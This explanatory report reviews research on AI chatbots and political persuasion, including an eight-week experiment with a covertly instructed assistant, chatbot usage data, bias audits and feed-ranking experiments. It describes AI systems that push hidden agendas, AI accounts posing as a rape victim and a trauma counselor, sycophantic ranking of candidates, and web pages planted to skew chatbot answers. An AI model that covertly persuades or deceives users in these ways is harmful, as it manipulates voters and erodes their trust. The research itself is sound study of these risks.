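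Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure, but the study had no comparison group that did not talk with a chatbot. Some of the increase could have come from getting used to the tasks or answering the same questions every day. The analysis also leaves out the people who began the conversations but did not complete all five, about 10 percent, who may have been the ones who liked the chatbot least.

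The table shows how long each experiment followed people and whether it measured their political views.

| Experiment | Use of the AI | Political attitudes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | One session | Yes |
| Potter and colleagues | One conversation | Yes |
| Jakesch and colleagues | One writing task | Yes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, described by Dolan | One writing task | Yes |
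| Rathje and colleagues | One brief conversation | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | No |

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues began weeks before people used the assistant, which made the starting point more reliable but did not show whether the change in opinion lasted. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues followed political attitudes through repeated use, but it tested arguments that researchers had hidden in the conversations rather than a model's own slant or its tendency to agree.

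## An eight-week field experiment on hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by secretly instructing an everyday assistant to argue about a policy. They built their own chatbot, which let them control its instructions and see how often it made an argument. The experiment ran in the summer and early fall of 2026.

### The assistant and its users

The chatbot, OurAI, worked much like ChatGPT or Claude. It offered web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest. Users could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 (the default) and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences.

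The team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for using the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This settling-in period made the test more realistic than most survey experiments, which use a chatbot that participants have never seen, because people may listen more to one they know.

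In early August, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against their view of universal basic income when an opening arose | Autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against their view of universal basic income |

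Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected persuasion to be easier on this topic. Many Americans have no settled opinion on it, and politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas. UBI relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and personal finances, so an assistant can bring it up more naturally than abortion or immigration. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it as a response to job losses.

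The assistant received its hidden instruction under the heading "Private confidential goals." When a conversation touched on subjects such as taxes, automation or poverty, it was supposed to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no suitable subject came up, it was supposed to leave UBI out. Another model checked each insertion, and before the user saw the reply, the system deleted any closing paragraph that seemed forced.

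### How often the argument got through

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily digest and conversation starters about economic topics to the home page, with the same features for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had come across UBI. Without the new features, reaching that share would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

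People in the stealth group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each, and UBI arose in about 3.4 percent of them. In many of those, the assistant mentioned the policy without clearly taking its assigned side. Arguments against UBI were harder to fit in, and the assistant often began them by acknowledging the policy's benefits. On average, the assistant argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per participant over the eight weeks.

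### Eight weeks against one conversation

The final survey included a chat and asked three questions about UBI both before and after it. The answers before the chat show the effect of the eight weeks, and the answers after it show the effect of the single conversation. The table gives 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
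| Attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude, points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is small and might be zero, since its interval begins just below zero before rounding. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a preregistered one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the side the assistant argued (p = 0.025). None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect, and the estimates did not grow over time. An effect much above 0.07 SD would be hard to reconcile with the data.

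### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The stealth effect is an average over the whole group, including people who never met an argument. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The complier effect is therefore:

**0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD**

The researchers report 0.068, calculated before rounding, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. If rarity were the only explanation, people who met an argument would have moved about as far as those who had the overt conversation. The stealth group's average would then have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found.

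If a neutral mention of UBI also changed some people's opinions, the complier estimate is too high, and the gap between the two kinds of persuasion is wider than it appears.

One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the hidden arguments were short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Information density is strongly associated with persuasion, so a brief remark would probably have less effect. The overt chatbot could also answer objections, while the stealth assistant made its remark and went back to the user's question.

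Timing also affects the comparison, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, while someone in the stealth group might have seen their only argument weeks earlier. About a quarter of those who took the final survey had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before it. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect.

Taken at face value, these figures split the tenfold gap into three factors. About half of the stealth group met the argument. When they had met it recently, its effect was about two fifths that of an overt conversation. The average effect across everyone who met it was about half the recent effect. Multiplying 0.36 by these three fractions gives roughly 0.034. The split is approximate because people's own use of the assistant determined who had met the argument recently, and because the 0.14 estimate has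 a standard error of 0.05.

The overt effect would presumably have faded too. If 40% of it remained after a month, as in some earlier experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, which is four times the stealth effect rather than ten times. The team had planned to measure this with a second survey four weeks later but canceled the survey because the stealth effect was so small.

More exposure did not produce a detectably larger effect. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the settling-in period to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening to persuade them. People in the top third of the stealth group by predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. Repetition may still have an effect, because if one argument moves a person by less than a tenth of a standard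 deviation, the effect of one more would be too small for this experiment to detect.

### Checking the models and the method

Both models changed people's opinions in an earlier test, so a weak model does not explain the result. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested the models on 1,000 people from an online panel. Some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot argued against their view of UBI. Compared with a conversation on another topic, DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. Claude models were also the most persuasive in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

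Both panel results are well above the 0.36 SD that the overt conversation produced among the voters who used OurAI. People on survey panels may be easier to persuade than voters recruited by email, though the tests may also have differed in other ways.

A side experiment during the settling-in period tested whether a hidden instruction could work when people were sure to discuss the topic. In late July, the researchers randomly assigned participants an assistant that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. Neither assistant revealed its instruction. The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one.

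Three weeks later, the difference was down to 0.10 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following weeks. By the final survey, nine weeks after the instructions ended, it had fallen to 0.03 SD, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. Most of the change was in beliefs about harm. People with the one-sided assistant were less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful.

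Velez and colleagues present this as a test of a similar instruction under conditions closer to a survey experiment. But the instruction was much more forceful than the one for UBI. The assistant had to present the strongest evidence of benefits, leave out harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches toward favorable sources. The larger effect may come from this fuller argument as well as from guaranteed discussion. The researchers also did not register this experiment in advance. Still, it suggests that when people discuss a topic at some length with a familiar assistant, its slant can shift their views, and some of the shift can last for weeks.

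### What users noticed

Although most members of the stealth group saw few or no arguments, the group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that OurAI was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to say that it felt biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Each of these shifts was about three to four times as large, in standard deviations, as the change in their views on UBI.

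Their behavior did not change detectably. They trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages, although some participants may have stayed on the platform only because they were paid to use it regularly. The consent form also mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, which may have made participants more alert to it than ordinary users would be.

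A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot argue more openly, but it would then be much easier to catch. People whose chatbot argued openly rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than the control group rated theirs. The researchers also generated overt replies to 437 messages that had prompted a hidden argument in the experiment. A separate model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the hidden argument higher in 67 percent of the pairs.

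Outsiders might also detect a campaign that users missed. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies, so auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice when the answers change. This would be harder if a company used the instruction only with certain users, as Velez and colleagues did.

### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Many people are open to argument about UBI, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more partisan subject or in a prominent election. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than unpaid use might. The added news story and conversation starters created still more.

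Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues in the British experiments, did not train the models to be more persuasive. A company could also slant the sources its assistant retrieves, or have it lean left or right across many topics instead of arguing about one. People who have relied on an assistant for years may trust it more than participants trusted OurAI after a month. The effect was larger among participants who trusted the assistant at the start (0.060 SD, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

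Of the voters the team emailed, fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who took part were more Democratic and more likely to vote than the average registered voter, so other voters might respond differently.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into the kind of conversation that persuades them. Simon (2026) had made a similar argument almost three months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part.

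Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the largest survey experiments, acknowledge this limit, writing that it remained unclear how far people would voluntarily sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, gives the same caution in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides some direct evidence on attention from the 2026 midterm elections. It describes a campaign that used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and between 10 and 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. The reply rate was similar to the 0.9 percent of people who had a real conversation in the trial on Meta's platforms by Chen and colleagues.

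Tadepalli also points to the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated ads, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because the experiments found the largest effects in conversations, and these were ads. Polls can also miss by four points for many reasons, so an effect of half a point couldn't be detected in the results.

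The same essay notes that foreign propaganda operations using ChatGPT have rarely found an audience. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. Such reports cover only the operations the company caught, and undetected ones might have done better.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the low visible impact of AI persuasion than to the experiments, but explains why experiments could understate the danger. Researchers generally cannot let a chatbot lie about who it is, while a dishonest operator can. Researchers in Zurich broke this rule in a covert trial, running AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counselor. The AI accounts changed minds more often than about 98 percent of the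 forum's users.

The Reddit trial shows that AI can persuade people outside a survey when they have already chosen to argue. It does not show that an assistant can draw users into an argument when they came for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, and the stealth assistant mostly failed to do so. The two results are compatible, and the risk depends heavily on where people encounter the chatbot.

Velez and colleagues accept that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election. If 30 percent of voters used an assistant with a hidden slant and their support for a ballot measure rose by one percentage point, the measure would gain 0.3 points overall, enough to decide a very close vote. But the one-point estimate is not distinguishable from zero, and it comes from an assistant that argued against each person's existing view. An operator trying to pass a measure would gain votes only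 from people who did not already support it.

Political use of chatbots may also grow. During the eight weeks, about 0.7 percent of conversations on OurAI concerned the midterms, and the share for Claude is similarly small, according to company records. A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still reach many people over time. UBI came up in 3.4 percent of conversations and reached 60 percent of the stealth group. People who ask an assistant how to vote also give it an opening to persuade them, and they are likely to read the whole answer. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than most, and their views tend to be harder to change. The experiment provides little evidence about such conversations because it mainly tested brief remarks on a subject that few users had raised.

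## What people ask chatbots about politics and what the chatbots answer

In the eight-week experiment, few conversations gave the assistant a chance to make its hidden arguments. Usage records from commercial chatbots show how often people bring up politics themselves. Audits ask a deployed system a fixed set of questions and score its answers, which shows what people are likely to read when they bring up politics.

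### How often politics comes up

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, uses data Anthropic released on real conversations in April and May 2026. The data give totals by topic, month and state. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing.

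Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. That figure probably misses some conversations that guided a choice. If someone lists their priorities and asks how each candidate compares, the answer counts as an analysis, but it may still make clear whom to vote for.

The analysis also estimates how much an election increases political use. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight had enough data to compare April with May. In those eight, politics rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent of conversations. In 22 states with later primaries, that share barely changed. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the effect of nationwide events, such as a big news story. This leaves an increase of about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent.

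With only eight states, the rise could be due to chance, so Free Systems ran the same comparison on 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics. If primaries made no difference, politics would rank that high about 1 to 2 percent of the time. The true effect may be larger than 20 percent, because the baseline was April, when Google searches for "primary election" had already begun to climb in those states.

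Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). It published a second set of figures after the vote, in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| What counts | Period in 2026 | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics or public records | April and May | About 0.5% |
| Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | Late September | 5.75% |
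| Specifically about elections or voting | Late September | 0.51% |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | Late September | 0.01% |
| Touches on politics, broadly defined | Election Day | About 10% |
| Specifically about elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |

The figures in the first two rows differ more than tenfold, mostly because the analyses differ in which conversations they count as political. Free Systems used data that assign each conversation to its main topic. Anthropic's broad category includes any conversation that touches on politics, such as a student researching housing policy or someone trying to use a government service. Anthropic's narrow category happens to give almost the same figure as the Free Systems analysis, but it covers different conversations, since much political talk has nothing to do with an election.

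The two figures on advice are similar as shares of all conversations. Three percent of half a percent is 0.015 percent, and Anthropic's figure is 0.01 percent. Both are rough, and 0.01 percent of a sample of 250,000 is at most about 25 conversations.

Between late September and Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting rose about tenfold. The rest of the broad category stayed near 5 percent, so almost all of the growth came from questions about the election. Free Systems had predicted that politics would reach about 0.7 percent in the fall, based on Oregon, where turnout in the May primary was unusually high. That prediction used a different category and covered a longer period, so the Election Day figure does not show that it was wrong. But an average over weeks doesn't show how much of the use comes in the last few days, when people are deciding on the less familiar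 parts of the ballot.

Use has also grown since the last presidential election. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, Anthropic reported at the time that election-related activity made up less than half a percent of use, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the vote. The figures covered business customers as well as the consumer app, which would have lowered the percentages.

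### From conversations to voters

A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. Suppose 1,000 people each have 50 conversations in a month, and 100 of them ask about the election in two of their conversations. The election then accounts for 200 of 50,000 conversations, or 0.4 percent, although 10 percent of the people asked about it. The share of conversations can also be larger than the share of people, if a few people start a new conversation for every race on the ballot.

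Claude's users are not typical of chatbot users either, and outsiders have little to compare them with. According to Free Systems, Google's report on how people use Gemini does not separate political uses in enough detail. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions for the analyses they publish, and that public collections of conversations contain too much casual use. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude's usage data.

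Surveys count people directly. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports on 5,273 adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in mid-October. Eight percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the purposes of the 427 people in that group, with a margin of error of 5.7 points:

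- 76 percent wanted candidates' positions on issues.
- 71 percent were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere.
- 65 percent wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers.
- 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.
- 40 percent wanted practical information, such as where to vote.

Forty percent of 8 percent is about 3 percent of all adults. The gap between this and the 0.01 percent figure arises partly because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. Pew counted anyone who had sought such suggestions even once, and "how to choose" covers more than asking a chatbot to name a candidate. Some people may also have remembered a comparison of candidates as a suggestion.

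Other polls give higher figures because their questions were different. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, a measure of expected rather than actual use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent did so at least occasionally. Yet 63 percent were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

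In the May poll, 9 percent of voters who had not decided between the parties planned to use a chatbot, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican voters. Undecided voters were also less likely to plan on using any of the other sources, as Zaller's model would predict. In the same poll, 62 percent of voters said they would rely on Google Search, which often displays an AI-written summary above the links. Far more voters may therefore have read AI answers about candidates than sought them out.

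### What voters did with the answers

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot replied that it should not tell anyone how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria Johnson chose. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's movement. On immigration, ChatGPT listed the Republican senator's record and noted that it had found much less material on the Democratic challenger. It did not assume that she held her party's usual positions.

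Johnson also called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" that follows the user's leanings. Researchers who spoke to NPR raised the same concern, and experiments on sycophancy support it. A voter who supplies the criteria and gets back a ranking may become more confident in their choice without learning anything that could have changed it.

A chatbot that declines to give voting advice can end up giving it when the user rephrases the question. A New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles whom Claude at first declined to advise. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic voting options to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the mayoral runoff. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a council member. Bass and Raman both advanced to the runoff.

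Requests like hers were rare overall but much more common in contests that get little coverage. Anthropic found that people were far more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Campaigns and chatbots have also persuaded people most on ballot measures, so a low overall rate of advice-seeking is less reassuring for those than for a Senate race.

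### How auditors score political slant

Slanted assistants can shift their users' views in experiments, so it matters whether the chatbots people actually use are slanted. Researchers have three main ways to find out.

The oldest way to measure a model's political leanings is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models, and most of their answers were left of center. Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but they force a model to agree or disagree with short statements, which few users ask it to do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely, and that small changes in wording also changed their answers.

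A second method uses paired prompts. The auditor makes the same request from each side, for example an essay for stricter voter identification laws and one against them, and checks whether the model puts equal effort into both. This is closer to real use, but auditors can learn little from it about which way a model leans when a user asks an open question.

The third method is to ask people how slanted they find the replies. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions, collecting some 180,000 ratings. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all of the models as leaning left. Democrats also perceived this lean, though less strongly than Republicans, so the result does not come only from conservatives objecting to answers they dislike.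 People perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people rated the replies as less slanted, and Republicans became more interested in using the models.

Ratings measure how fair an answer seems to readers, which may differ from how fair it is. When the evidence favors one party's position, many readers will see an accurate answer as slanted and a compromise between the parties' positions as neutral. Westwood and colleagues' method therefore cannot distinguish a biased answer from an accurate one that readers dislike.

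The three methods can give the same model three different scores. Suppose a questionnaire requires a model to agree or disagree that the minimum wage should rise. The model agrees, so the questionnaire places it on the left. It writes equally good essays for and against a rise, so it gets a perfect score for balance. When asked an open question about whether the wage should rise, it covers both sides but starts with the benefits, and readers from both parties rate it slightly left. None of these scores is wrong, but the third is probably the most relevant to voters because most political conversations are requests for explanation.

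A left–right scale can also miss a slant. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested how four chatbots advised voters with different views. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, regardless of what the voter had said. Averaged on a left–right scale, those answers might look balanced, but several parties in the center hardly appeared, even for voters whose views matched theirs.

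### Developers' own scores

AI companies also publish results, which deserve more caution because the company chooses the questions, the scoring and what to release. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent on a paired-prompt test. A model loses points if, for example, it defends one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence. Anthropic has released the prompts and method so others can repeat the test. It ran an earlier round on competitors' models in November 2025, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Because so many models score near the top, the test does little to distinguish the best ones.

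For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It scored the replies for faults such as presenting an opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The models did well on neutral prompts and less well on emotionally charged ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Like the usage shares, that figure is a percentage of all use, so it could hide a much higher rate among political replies. If one reply in 200 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 2 percent of the political ones.

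Anthropic also tested how two of its models handle 300 legitimate election requests and 300 harmful ones, such as writing election misinformation. The models responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 percent of the time. Those rates fell to 94 and 90 percent in longer simulated conversations where someone tried to enlist them in a covert influence campaign. These tests focus on misuse by users and don't measure how often the models give users wrong information, such as an incorrect polling date.

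### Whether the answers are right

For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI to voters' basic questions, such as how to register or who was running. It ran the tests in six swing states in the fall of 2025 and the following winter. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6 percent. According to CyberScoop, the testers used the free version of ChatGPT and ran some of the Google tests from accounts with a history of visiting websites that cast doubt on elections.

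An answer that leaves out the official site can still be correct, so those percentages are not error rates. The omission matters because registration rules and deadlines change, and a voter who gets an outdated answer needs somewhere to check it. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates.

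Developers have tried to reduce such errors by having chatbots search the web and by pointing people to outside sources. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, the two models tested searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. These rates don't measure whether the models found current information or reported it correctly. When someone asks about registration or polling places, Claude also displays a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide.

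Chatbots' answers about the news can be unreliable even when they search for information. In the largest test of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was sourcing. In 31 percent of answers, a citation was missing or misleading, or the cited article did not support the claim. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, such as outdated information or invented details. Seventy-six percent of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mostly with sourcing.

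The headline figure therefore mixes false statements with true ones that carry a bad citation, and the 20 percent figure is more relevant to readers worried about being misinformed. The broadcasters tested free versions of the assistants in mid-2025, and newer models may do better. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which made sourcing errors easier to catch and perhaps more likely. News organizations have an interest in the result because the assistants compete with them for readers, but the journalists could readily judge whether an answer matched what their own newsroom had published.

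These results are consistent with the British trials in which people learned as much from chatbots as from searching the internet. The audits compared chatbot answers with a professional standard, while the trials compared chatbots with internet searches, which also turn up errors.

### Changing the answers from inside

A company can change what its chatbot says to everyone by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. On May 14, 2025, for example, Grok's replies on the social network X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white farmers. The next day xAI, which makes Grok, said someone had broken its rules by making an unauthorized change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and a review of future prompt changes,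 and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

People noticed within hours because the claim kept appearing where it made no sense. They would detect a subtler change, such as the quiet favoring of certain sources that Velez and colleagues describe, only if someone had asked the same questions before and after it. The New York Times did this with Grok later in 2025, asking successive versions the same 41 political questions. By July, after xAI revised the prompt, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders connect such a shift to its cause, but a company can also change a model's answers through training, which leaves no text to inspect.

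### Changing the answers from outside

When a chatbot searches the web, it builds its answer from a handful of pages, so people who have no access to its instructions can still gain some control over the answer by writing those pages. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of rewriting a page to make AI search engines use more of it. Adding quotations, statistics and citations increased a page's visibility in the answers by up to 40 percent.

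Political campaigns can use this. The Democratic challenger in West Virginia had published little on immigration, so ChatGPT could tell Johnson little about her position. A detailed page on her website would probably have supplied that information. Publishing one is ordinary campaigning and may help voters. Other attempts to influence chatbots are closer to propaganda. In September 2025, a firm led by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, registered as an agent for Israel under a $6 million contract. Part of the work was to create websites and other content intended to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The filing does not show whether any answers changed.

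Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is aimed at AI systems, because it republishes huge numbers of articles but has few human readers. It is the best-known suspected operation of this kind, and researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in about 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of four chatbots, in which only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites.

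Much of the gap between the two percentages comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard asked only about stories it knew the network had published, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. Alyukov and colleagues used a broader set of questions, and the Pravda sites appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that few reliable pages covered. They argue that the chatbots used propaganda when they found no better sources, and were not absorbing it in general. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users meet a false story, because neither set of prompts was a sample of what people ask.

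If Alyukov and colleagues are right, flooding the internet with articles will do little to change what chatbots say about the war in Ukraine, because thousands of news outlets cover it. A single page could still change their answers on a subject nobody else has written about. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, showed this in 2026 by posting a made-up ranking of the technology reporters best at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it.

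Voters ask chatbots about obscure subjects. In Pew's survey, most of the people who used chatbots for the election were checking a claim they had seen elsewhere. If the claim is a rumor, it may appear only on the sites that spread it. Others wanted help with judicial races, where a candidate's own website may provide most of the available information.

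## Field experiments on social media feeds

Few people ask chatbots about politics, but social media feeds show people political posts unrequested. When Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues screened American users of X for an experiment, they found that politics and social issues made up 17 percent of posts in the average feed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). That compares with about 6 percent of conversations with Claude, by Anthropic's broadest definition. A feed algorithm therefore has many more chances to influence political views. To find out whether it does, researchers have switched the algorithm off for some users, switched it on for others, and reordered the posts it shows.

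### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes likes, replies and reposts. Twitter, now X, published its formula in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each post a user might see, models trained on past behavior estimate the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

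**score = chance of a like × weight of a like + chance of a reply × weight of a reply + …**

Suppose a feed's ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photo with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. An angry post about a senator, with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so it appears higher. The formula can favor political posts that people want to argue with, even though it doesn't include whether a post is political.

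Twitter's formula also gave a high weight to the chance that a user would mark a post as uninteresting. The system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though Narayanan warns that this doesn't translate directly into a proportional increase in readers.

X has since rebuilt its system. The version it released in January 2026 removed most of the hand-written rules, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*, describes a Grok-based model that predicts each type of engagement, and the system still combines the predictions into a weighted score. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it might seem. A trained model now controls the selection, and its criteria are harder to read than written rules.

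### Switching the algorithm off

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram by replacing them with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, on the experiment. For three months around the 2020 US election, a random group of consenting users had the chronological feed, while a control group kept the usual one.

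The change greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms and greatly altered what they saw. A larger share of the content was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, people also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings toward the two parties did not change significantly. Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) quotes the article's conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects."

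This result reflects the combined effect of all the changes. Seeing more untrustworthy posts might have made people more hostile to the other party, while seeing fewer insults might have made them less hostile. If the two effects were about equal, average hostility would stay the same even though both kinds of content affected it.

Facebook's algorithm also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that after the election Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to make untrustworthy news less visible. The control group therefore did not see Facebook's normal feed. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent.

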